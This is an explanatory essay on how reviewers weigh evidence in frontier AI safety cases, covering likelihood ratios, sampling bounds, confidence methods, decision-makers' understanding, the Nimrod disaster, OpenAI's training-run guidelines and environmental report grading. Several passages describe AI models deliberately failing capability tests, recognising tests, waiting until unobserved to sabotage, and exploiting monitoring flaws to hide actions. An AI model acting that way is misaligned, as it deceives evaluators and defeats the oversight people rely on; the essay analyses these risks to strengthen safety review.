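The likelihood ratio expresses the question behind the grades exactly. For a claim C and evidence E, it is P(E | C) / P(E | not C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the model then fails a test for it. A model without the capability has a 95% chance of failing, since it might pass by luck. A model with the capability has a 30% chance of failing, perhaps because the testers wrote poor instructions. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.17, so the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1 (93%).

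If the testers improve the test until a capable model would fail it with probability only 0.05, the ratio becomes 19 and the odds rise to 76 to 1 (98.7%). The chance that the model has the capability falls from 7.3% to 1.3%, although the developer would report the same result, a fail.

A reader therefore needs to know how often a capable model would have failed the test, which can't be determined from the score alone. The obvious way to find out is to give the test to a model or person known to have the ability. Testing skilled people partly serves this purpose, so DeepMind's shortage of human results is more serious than it may look.

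Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the logarithm of this ratio as one measure of how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. On the logarithmic scale, the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up. Their most recent treatment, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), uses a separate figure for confidence, the probability of the claim given the evidence. It makes sense to report both, because the final confidence alone doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. In the example, the reviewer was already 80% confident before the test and 93% confident after it.

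### Why a second test may add little

If the model in the first example fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the odds rise from 12.7 to about 40 to 1. But a capable model that failed one test will probably fail a similar test for the same reason. If it does so with probability 0.90, and an incapable model fails again with probability 0.99, the ratio for the second test is only 1.1, and the odds rise to about 14 to 1.

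DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, nine of which required the model to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues estimated that there were only about three truly distinct tests. With the invented ratio of 3.2 per test and the same starting odds, eleven independent failures would give odds of more than a million to one that the model lacked the ability, while three would give 127 to 1. Treating all eleven tests as independent would therefore overstate the odds by a factor of about ten thousand.

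Tests that look different can still be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every test. A capable model would then fail all the tests at least 5% of the time, however many the developer runs, so the combined ratio can't exceed 20 and the odds can't exceed 80 to 1.

To get past that limit, the developer needs evidence that would not go wrong in the same way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, including test results, studies of a model's internal workings, expert judgement and data from real use. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests. A study of the model's internal workings might have added more than a twelfth test would have, even if it was less precise.

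### When a capable model fails, and when every model passes

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance from a model, for example by improving its instructions, giving it suitable tools or allowing it more attempts. Weak elicitation makes a capable model more likely to fail, which lowers the likelihood ratio. DeepMind accepted that a failed test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do, partly because developers keep improving the software around it. A reader should check how much effort the testers made, and whether it matched what a determined user or the company's own engineers would do after release.

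Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is a problem for any evaluation, especially one of situational awareness, because recognising a test is an example of that ability. Barrett and colleagues point out that even limited strategic awareness could give a model both a reason to do badly on purpose and the ability to do so. The test could then become less informative as the model became more capable, and they complain that DeepMind had no way to detect this.

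A model that leaves the configuration file alone may have missed the opportunity, or it may have noticed it and not acted. Repeating the same test won't show which explanation is right. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work would help, as would looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity, though neither would be conclusive.

A test is saturated when nearly every current model passes it. If a dangerous model would pass with probability 0.99 and a harmless one with probability 0.90, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.1. A pass is therefore weak evidence of danger, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that its model lacks the capability. The developer needs either to use a harder test or to show instead that its safeguards would contain a capable model.

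Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often compare an AI system with people or existing software that nobody formally certified, and infer that the system is safe because it is no worse. This comparison can be useful, particularly if the new system would replace the old one, but it does not show that the old one was safe or that the new one's failures are as manageable.

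### What testing can say about rare catastrophes

The rule of thumb that gave 1.5% for the test of M is called the rule of three. If a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

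The bound shrinks slowly, so showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without one, and one in a billion takes three billion. A low rate can also add up to many failures. Suppose the company checks 3,000 of M's ordinary changes and finds no sabotage, so the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If M writes 50,000 changes over its six months, about 50 of them could still be harmful. This estimate also assumes that the checkers would recognise sabotage.

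Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about systems that run continuously. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, their best estimate of its chance of surviving another *n* hours is about 50%. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take roughly 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

The rule requires trials to be independent and to resemble real use, so running a million automated tests is not enough by itself, even though it is far cheaper for an AI developer than flying a million hours is for an aircraft manufacturer. If what matters is a situation that nobody thought to include, a million variations on fifty scenarios are closer to fifty trials than to a million. A scheming model would not fail at random either, since it could wait until nobody was checking.

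Aviation authorities can certify aircraft because they have more than test results, especially a detailed understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that level of understanding is infeasible for current AI and that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. They recommend placing less trust in the AI and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check by established methods. If a model attempted something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and an independent safeguard missed one attempt in 1,000, harm would occur about once in a million tasks. Ordinary testing could establish each of those rates. The developer would still have to show that the two kinds of failure were independent, which is difficult if the model can learn what the safeguard tends to miss.

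### Asking the staff

A developer can also survey its employees, for example on whether a model could do a junior researcher's job or whether the company's monitoring would catch sabotage. Employees see the model doing real work, so their answers may avoid some of the problems of transfer, and are also easy to collect.

Graydon and Holloway explain why experts' opinions of a method are weak evidence that it works. In one survey they discuss, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a new method for assessing evidence. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, eight were neutral and nobody disagreed. But respondents sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, and the papers reporting the survey described no attempt to prevent this. Nor had anybody shown that the experts could tell whether the method was accurate, which might depend on subtle details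 that a presentation would not reveal.

Both problems apply inside an AI company, where employees may also own shares whose value depends on the release. METR's reviewers have criticised a staff survey by Anthropic. A survey is informative only to the extent that staff would have answered differently if the claim were false, so it is better to ask them what they have seen than to ask for a verdict. "How many of the model's changes did you reject last week?" is harder to answer from general optimism than "Is our oversight adequate?"

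### Evidence about how the work was done

Every calculation so far assumes that the developer ran the test properly and that staff are using the version it tested. Evidence for this comes from the company's processes, and one of the reviewers' counter-cases was about the lack of such evidence in DeepMind's safety case. A model working inside the company might be able to change the software that runs an evaluation. A reader should therefore be able to find out who, or what, had permission to alter the tests and whether anybody independently checked the results.

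Keeping track of the model version is especially difficult for companies that build products on another developer's model. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update the model without notice, which can undermine evidence collected before the change. A product team's safety case may therefore be out of date even if the team has changed nothing. At a minimum, the team needs to record which version it tested and have a way to detect updates.

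It is easy to produce process evidence that proves very little. Graydon and Holloway examined a method that rates confidence in a hazard log (the running record of possible harms) by asking whether someone independent checked it, whether a named manager can confirm that independence, whether attendance records exist for the relevant workshops, and whether there is information on people's competence. They imagined that one engineer writes the log and another checks it, and that both have a long history of incompetence. Every answer could still be an emphatic yes, even to the question about competence, because a record of someone's incompetence is information on their competence.

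It is better to ask what the process has achieved. If a company says its test software is protected, has anyone tried to tamper with it? If a manager can stop a deployment, when did they last do so? A company that has never stopped a deployment may have had no reason to, but a reader would want to know how close it has come.

### Can a single number express confidence?

A decision-maker may reasonably want to know how confident to be overall. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can express this, but they give numbers a limited role. In their method, the reviewer first makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether the argument is logically sound, and decides whether the evidence for each basic claim is strong enough. Only then does the reviewer assign probabilities to the evidence and carry them up through the argument to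 the top-level claim. The reviewer separately estimates the likelihood and consequences of any remaining doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby see the overall probability as mainly useful for assessing these doubts and for less critical systems, where a developer might accept lower confidence to save effort.

Graydon and Holloway had by then reviewed twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any of them worked. The usual support was a single example with a plausible answer. They produced counterexamples to nine of the methods. (Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, that all the methods could give implausible results, is slightly too strong. Two of the other three came without a worked example to copy, and the example for the third was unsuitable.)

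In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them weakens so much that its rating falls from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall rating falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hides the problem. If the analyst then relabels 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the overall rating drops to 0.08, though nothing about the system has changed. Under another method, when confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

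Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers analysts must enter, and few instructions for using the result to make a decision. They worried that people would trust the result too much because it looked precise.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 with a new method. They say the counterexamples mostly arise when people calculate confidence in an argument that is already unsound. In Assurance 2.0, a claim rated 0.05 would fail the logical check, so nobody would go on to calculate confidence in the argument. They also dropped their earlier rules for general use, because multiplying the confidence in every claim, or adding up the doubts, always produces a very low figure for a large argument and takes almost no account of how its parts fit together. The new method distinguishes claims that cover separate parts of a problem from claims that address the same concern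 in diverse ways, where a second claim can raise confidence. It still multiplies by confidence in the side claims that a step depends on, so multiplying confidence in the premises that link M's test to safety in use would still be appropriate.

This answers the counterexamples but leaves much of the difficulty, because someone still has to decide whether each claim is true enough to pass the logical check. That decision is easy at 0.05 and much harder at 0.7. Their answer to the relabelling problem is that an analyst who splits one test campaign into ten should have less confidence in each part, but this also relies on analysts making the adjustment.

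Graydon and Holloway asked for more than a method without known counterexamples. They wanted researchers to show that different people get similar results from the same argument, that equivalent ways of writing an argument don't produce very different results, and that systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The last would be especially hard to show for frontier AI, because there are few safety cases and catastrophes will hopefully be rare.

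Vague words can mislead as badly as false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on a numerical risk estimate that did not reflect engineers' serious doubts. A reviewer who gives a verbal or numerical estimate should explain what it means and where it came from.

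Researchers are still looking for better methods. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) let reviewers express their confidence in ordinary, deliberately vague terms. A computer represents these terms as fuzzy sets, which something can belong to partly, and combines them using rules that people can inspect. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) covers updating confidence while a system is running, which would suit a model that generates new monitoring data every day. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse, but mainly to make comparative judgements, since it may not be possible to give an absolute probability for the top-level claim. In a study cited in that paper, at most two of 19 practitioners identified Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

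Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a simple formula for overall risk, which is useful even with rough inputs. If *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ the risk if it is correct and *R*₂ the risk if it is not, the overall risk is *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a reviewer is 99% confident in the argument, and the chance would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Further testing that halved the developer's estimate would barely change the total, while raising confidence in the argument to 99.9% would reduce it to about two in a million.

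## Whether the decision-maker can understand and use the document

If a reviewer is 99% confident in a safety argument, the decision-maker still needs to know what the other 1% consists of. Executives and officials rarely read a safety case as closely as its reviewers do. They may get a summary and a meeting before being asked to sign. Even if the claim is clear and the evidence is decent, they can make a bad decision because they misunderstood what they were accepting.

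### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister appointed by the British government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, dating from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, the Ministry of Defence's project team completed it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In 2004, BAE presented its part to the ministry as finished, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and about 30% "unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. Haddon-Cave found that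 BAE's representatives deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were in this state. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that careful work on it would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

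The Nimrod safety case shows how little a signature can mean. The ministry relied on BAE and QinetiQ, and QinetiQ relied on BAE, so what looked like several checks amounted to barely one. A decision-maker could have asked how many hazards were still open without understanding fuel systems. Because the safety case was bad as well as badly used, it doesn't show that a good document can fail.

Haddon-Cave recommended that future safety cases be short, accessible and easy to understand. He also wanted organisations to write their own, so that the people who ran the system would learn from the work.

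### Why a good document is weaker evidence than it was

Writing a good safety case used to require detailed knowledge of the system, so a good case was reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this evidence is becoming weaker for two reasons. Developers are under pressure to work faster, which leaves less time for scrutiny. They also increasingly use AI to write documents, which can be coherent even if nobody at the company understands them.

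If AI tools help people write clearly about systems they don't understand, a clear safety case becomes weaker evidence that its author understands the system. Suppose 90% of authors who understand their system would produce a clear, well-organised safety case, but only 10% of authors who don't. A reader who starts with even odds can then be 90% confident that the author of a clear document understands the system. If AI tools let 60% of the second group write an equally clear document, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 (90/10) to 1.5 (90/60), and the reader's confidence should fall to 60%. These figures are invented, but it seems hard to dispute that confidence should fall.

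AI also speeds up writing more than reading. A team might produce 200 pages in an afternoon, but an executive would still need a day or two to read them properly, and may not have that long before a launch. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained after leaving the company that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one person's account, but Robinson is better placed than most critics to know how much time the report writers had.

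### What the decision-maker has to understand

Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield both worked on the review of DeepMind's safety case. In their new method, published in August 2026, the decision-maker must understand four things:

- The safety justification, which is the claims, argument and evidence.
- The system and the environment in which it operates.
- The decision, including its purpose and what follows if it is wrong.
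- The reasons for considering this decision rather than an alternative.

A manager deciding whether engineers should use M, the invented coding model, for six months could easily forget to consider alternatives, such as an older model, even after mastering the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues therefore consider the manager's understanding insufficient if the manager can't justify the choice of decision, however well the manager knows the rest.

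The method produces two main documents. One is the Understanding Basis, in which experts on the system explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. It starts from an Assurance 2.0 safety case. The experts then check whether the argument holds together and whether its claims are tied to trustworthy evidence. They also compare the safety case with outside sources and explain any surprising differences.

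Another check is whether the document's simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are not literally true but help people understand. For example, the company testing M might treat each harmful change as an independent trial. That is false, since M could learn which tricks work, but it may be close enough to the truth for a decision about an internal billing tool. It is probably not close enough for a decision about the software that protects M's weights.

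Experts also have to check whether a safety case is too neat. The paper suggests asking whether its authors have left out awkward facts, smoothed away dissent or made the argument work "only by narrowing the system boundary". The usual consistency checks would miss these problems, because leaving out an awkward fact makes a document more consistent.

### Testing the decision-maker

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about their own knowledge. Its top-level claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. For each of the four things they must understand, they provide evidence of five capabilities. The questions about M below are invented.

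| Capability | What the decision-maker should be able to do | A question about M |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence | Why should catching 200 test changes tell us anything about changes M writes unprompted? |
| Explain | Describe the argument in their own words | How would you explain our safeguards to a customer? |
| Predict | Work out what happens if something changes | What if each human reviewer had twice as many changes to read? |
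| Challenge | Think of plausible doubts | What kind of sabotage did the red team not try? |
| Revise | Say what a different conclusion would require | What would we need before using M on more sensitive software? |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability for the decision-maker to demonstrate. This seems right, because someone can memorise an explanation but has to understand the argument to predict how a new fact would affect it. They also propose asking the decision-maker to defend the safety case without AI help, or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument.

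Nobody can check every part of a large safety case alone, so the method allows the decision-maker to rely on other people, but the decision-maker has to record where they do this and why their trust is justified. If the ministry had written down why it trusted QinetiQ, the obvious reason would have been that QinetiQ had checked BAE's work, and writing that down might have prompted someone to find out whether it was true.

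The decision-maker also lists in the statement what they do not understand, and records how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. A manager might not know how M's monitoring software scores a change, but this matters little if they know how often it misses one. If they don't know whether the software was running during the test, they should not approve M until they find out or can rely on someone who knows. The decision-maker records even a vague sense of unease and looks for its cause.

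### Two trials, and the test nobody took

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the experts and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

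The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for scheming, but that case covered deployment within Google and relied on Google's own oversight. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, whereas the earlier reviewers had put DeepMind's threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. A model could therefore cause nearly 100 times the damage RobotCorp would tolerate without contradicting DeepMind's claim.

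The team changed the decision instead of fixing that argument. They restricted the agent to the product development team, extended their analysis to the whole software development process and the robots' surroundings, and added safeguards. RobotCorp would now decide only whether to invest in more controls and evidence, and would decide on deployment later. When the team compared their safety case with British government guidance on insider threats, they also noticed that they had not considered whether an AI model could manipulate employees or help a malicious employee gain access to systems.

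These results are useful, but the trial had no comparison group. Four people with relevant expertise might have found the same problems in 12 weeks using another method.

In the second trial, the team applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. The team only sketched an Understanding Basis. They had no particular system to describe and had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence, but they could still identify less well-justified parts of the argument. This suggests that the method can organise a very uncertain debate, though it doesn't show that a decision-maker would understand the debate any better.

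The biggest gap is that nobody took the tests of understanding the team designed for all five capabilities. There is no evidence yet that these tests distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who don't. For RobotCorp, the team also did no analysis of residual risk and had too little evidence about the new safeguards to check them fully. Writing the personal statements did make team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety case.

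Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive could justify relying on a technology chief who relies on a head of research, who in turn relies on the safety engineers. The Personal Understanding Statement could also become paperwork, since AI can write one as easily as it can write a safety case. A decision-maker's answers to the five kinds of question, given in a meeting without notes, would be much better evidence of understanding than a signed form.

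### What they are being asked to accept

Approving a safety case means accepting the residual risk, which a decision-maker cannot sensibly do unless someone has described it. The hazards left unclassified in the Nimrod safety case are an extreme example of undescribed risk. The document should therefore state near the beginning how large its authors think the residual risk is, who would suffer the harm and who has to accept the risk. The person accepting it should be named, and should have the authority to refuse it and the budget to reduce it further. If "the company" accepts it, each manager can assume that another has thought about it.

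An executive can accept a financial loss on the company's behalf. If the harm would fall on the public, the executive's signature establishes who is responsible, but the people who could be harmed have not accepted the risk.

A safety case or risk report should also identify the weakest parts of its argument. Barrett and colleagues ask the experts to provide their own account of where understanding is limited. A decision-maker needs to know which two or three limitations could change the conclusion, and a list of forty in an appendix could technically meet the request without showing this.

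Approval often has conditions, such as restricting who can use a model or keeping a monitor running. Someone needs to check that each condition is met, and there needs to be a consequence if it isn't. The decision-maker also needs to see the expiry date and the events that would end the approval sooner. In a safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Once the model passes those limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

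For M, all of this could fit into one paragraph (the details are invented):

> By approving this, the head of engineering accepts that M might get a harmful change past us. We caught all 200 harmful changes in our test, so we would probably miss fewer than 1.5% of similar changes. Our weakest assumption is that M would be no better at unprompted sabotage than at prompted sabotage. Approval covers internal tools only, and a human must review every change. The approval ends on 31 March, or immediately if we update M, the monitoring fails or anyone finds a harmful change in live software.

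Environmental impact reports have plain-language summaries for a similar reason. Someone still has to check the summary against the full document, because short versions can leave out important qualifications, as the diagram in DeepMind's safety case did.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 make safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

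Under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case covers the model's alignment, the barriers that contain it and the systems that monitor it. Another team member then writes a dissent report, after looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The senior managers who can each veto a run include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report. A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin pausing all affected runs.

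Much of this would have helped with the Nimrod. It is hard to write an independent risk estimate without reading the safety case, so the dissent report is a better safeguard than another signature. But the dissenter is still a colleague and may not want to hold up a run that the company badly wants to finish. Giving several people vetoes helps only if each of them does some checking. OpenAI could use something like the Personal Understanding Statement for this.

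The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes. The guidelines address whether the account of residual risk is complete, but he worried about their reliance on listing risks. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to accept the residual risk, because a list includes only the dangers that somebody thought of. Whoever writes the safety case can partly address this by estimating how bad the outcome could be if their argument is wrong.

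OpenAI published the guidelines during a pause in training its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after publication, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before the restart, the company blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. The article mentions no safety case or dissent report. OpenAI may have prepared both, but the restart is not evidence that the new procedure worked.

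On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A flaw of this kind could invalidate a safety case that relies on monitoring, so under the guidelines OpenAI should pause the affected runs when one is found.

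By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a weaker commitment than saying they will be. The company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the same blogger (thezvi), praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. To judge whether the procedure improves decisions, outsiders would need to see a finished safety case together with the dissent report and the training team's reply.

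In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, with capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator who relied on perplexity alone might not know when to ask for a new safety case.

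## How environmental impact reports are reviewed and graded

Planning authorities have for decades judged reports from developers who want permission to build. The UK began to require environmental impact reports for certain projects in 1988, and a year later Raymond Colley, a student at the University of Manchester, developed a form for grading them. It grew into the Lee and Colley review package, a set of graded criteria with instructions. Tilakram (2018), in *Environmental Impact Assessments*, calls it the best-known and most widely used package of its kind.

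### What reviewers grade

*Reviewing the Quality of Environmental Statements and Environmental Appraisals* (Lee, Colley and colleagues, 1999) divides the review into four areas. Each area has several categories, which are split into sub-categories specific enough to check against the text.

| Review area | Categories | Sub-categories | Examples of what reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Description of the project and its surroundings | 5 | 18 | Size of the project, quantities of waste, what would happen to the area without it |
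| 2. Identification and evaluation of key impacts | 5 | 15 | Effects of accidents, methods of prediction, importance of each impact to society |
| 3. Alternatives and mitigation | 3 | 8 | Other possible sites, evidence that safeguards will work |
| 4. Communication of results | 4 | 11 | Layout, balance, a non-technical summary |
| Total | 17 | 52 | |

Reviewers give each item a letter grade. An A means the developer did the task well and left out nothing important, and a B allows minor omissions. A C means the work is barely satisfactory, and a D means it falls just short, even if parts of it are good. An E means there are significant omissions, and an F means the developer did important tasks very badly or not at all. The boundary between C and D matters most. A task is satisfactory if the report gives a decision-maker enough information to make an informed decision without further advice,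 so a long appendix doesn't raise the grade by itself.

Reviewers can also mark an item NA, for not applicable, which can distort the statistics. Huysamen (2019), in *EIA report quality in protected areas in South Africa*, graded 24 reports on projects in or near national parks, such as campsites and entrance gates. Only two projects had a production process to describe. Both reports described the process well, but the item is listed as 8% satisfactory because the percentage is out of all 24 reports.

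Lee and Colley's reviewers look for missing tasks, unsuitable methods, biased data and conclusions without reasons, which specialists can then investigate. They do not try to refute a report's findings or replace them with their own. This is almost the opposite of writing a counter-case, and it takes much less time. Lee and colleagues say that one person can review a 50-page report in about three hours, whereas DeepMind's reviewers spent roughly four person-months on one safety case. A non-specialist using the form would probably notice that a developer gave no source for its bird survey, but not that its ecologist had misidentified the birds.

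The criteria follow the order in which a developer should do the work, because later tasks depend on earlier ones. A report might propose a good safeguard for every impact it lists but miss the worst impact. Reviewers therefore have to keep earlier grades in mind when they assess later parts.

### Grading one category

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to open a quarry in a steep valley, and two reviewers are grading how well its report predicts the size of the impacts. This category has three sub-categories, which each reviewer grades independently after skimming the whole report.

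| Sub-category | What the quarry report contains | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Agreed grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data are sufficient, and the report explains any gaps | A week of noise measurements at four houses but none at the school, with a brief apology | C | C | C |
| Methods suit the size and importance of the impact | A standard formula for noise over flat ground | E | C | E |
| Predictions are measurable, with ranges where possible | 48–52 decibels at the nearest house | A | A | A |

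The second reviewer gave the method a C because an appendix, which the first reviewer had missed, says that the company tested the formula at an existing quarry. When they read the appendix together, they noticed that the existing quarry is on flat ground, so the test does not help, and they agreed on an E. Working separately revealed the disagreement. If they had worked together from the start, one might have deferred to the other.

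The reviewers now have to grade the whole category. Under the package's rules, they can't simply average the sub-category grades. They have to consider how important each sub-category is, along with anything else they have learned from the report. Here the precise prediction is of little use because it comes from the wrong formula, so they give the category a D. If they had counted A as 1 and F as 6 and averaged C, E and A, the result would have been 3, which is a C, and the category would have passed.

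The reviewers combine the category grades into a grade for each area, and the area grades into an overall grade, in the same way. They also write a paragraph or two on the report's main strengths and weaknesses. Lee and colleagues chose letters over numbers to discourage people from adding up the scores.

If each reviewer chooses the weights, two people with identical grades for the sub-categories can reach different overall grades. Fixed weights would solve this and make the priorities visible, but no fixed set can reflect that a prediction is only as good as the data and method behind it. To pull the quarry's average down to 3.5, halfway between C and D, the method would need half of the total weight. With those weights, a company that put made-up data (F) into the right formula (A) and got a precise prediction (A) would average 2.25, which is close to a B.

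### Items that a report has to pass

A report with a serious omission can still get a good overall grade, so the package adds two checks. A report probably meets the minimum legal requirements if it gets at least a C, or an NA, on 20 particular sub-categories. (The number rises to 22 under a 1997 European directive that gave more importance to alternatives.) The report is in "broad compliance" if it also gets at least a C in all four areas.

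The 20 sub-categories are gate items, meaning that a document that fails any one of them is unfit whatever its other scores. The quarry report's predictions would not make it fail this check, because the only sub-category on prediction among the 20 is the one on data. The report might still fail the second check if the reviewers thought the wrong formula was serious enough to fail the whole area on impacts.

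*Procedures for Reviewing EIA Reports* (2002), part of the United Nations Environment Programme's EIA Training Resource Manual, adapts the package and is stricter on this point. It marks essential items with two asterisks. If a report gets less than a C on any of them, the reviewer should return it to the developer for improvement or, where that isn't feasible, find another remedy. The data and the methods of prediction are both essential items, so the reviewer would return the quarry report.

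The manual oddly puts an asterisk on the estimated number of workers but not on the effects of accidents and abnormal operating conditions, an omission that would be hard to defend for a chemical plant. It also has many gates, 23 in the first three areas alone. If a decent report had an independent 97% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 23 only about half the time. A reviewer who found this too harsh might start giving Cs to work that deserved a D. A short list seems better, limited to items where a failure would make the document unfit.

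The manual warns that its form is not sufficient on its own. Someone also has to check legal compliance and the scientific quality of the work, and the public should have a chance to comment. The chapter that accompanies the form, the EIA Training Resource Manual's *Review of EIA quality* (2002), asks reviewers to separate crucial deficiencies from minor ones and offers three remedies:

- If the deficiencies are serious, the developer writes a supplement or a new report, and the decision waits.
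- If they are not serious, the developer adds an explanation or the authority attaches conditions to its approval, and the decision goes ahead.
- If they are not major but would take too long to fix, the developer monitors the uncertain impacts during the project and prepares corrective measures.

The third remedy is reasonable for quarry noise, because the company can buy quieter machines later, but much less so for irreversible harm, such as the loss of a rare species from the valley.

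### Scoring the project and the document separately

Lee and Colley's grades apply only to the report, so a good report on a terrible project can still get a high grade. A reader who sees a B might wrongly take it as a judgement on the project. According to the EIA Training Resource Manual, reviewers in some countries assess only the report, while others also give the project a green, yellow or red light for its environmental effects. Even then, the final decision is political and also depends on economic and social considerations.

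The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to give two ratings when it commented on another federal agency's draft report. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria* rated the project with a letter and the document with a number.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LO | The EPA has no objections to the project |
| EC | It has environmental concerns, and the project may need changes |
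| EO | It objects, and the project may need substantial changes |
| EU | The project is environmentally unsatisfactory and must not proceed as proposed |
| 1 | The draft is adequate |
| 2 | The draft has insufficient information, which the final version should include |
| 3 | The draft is inadequate, and the agency should revise it and ask for public comment again |

A rating of EU-1 therefore meant that the report was adequate but the project was unacceptable. EC-2 meant that the project's problems seemed manageable but the report left something out. A single grade would not distinguish these cases, which call for different responses.

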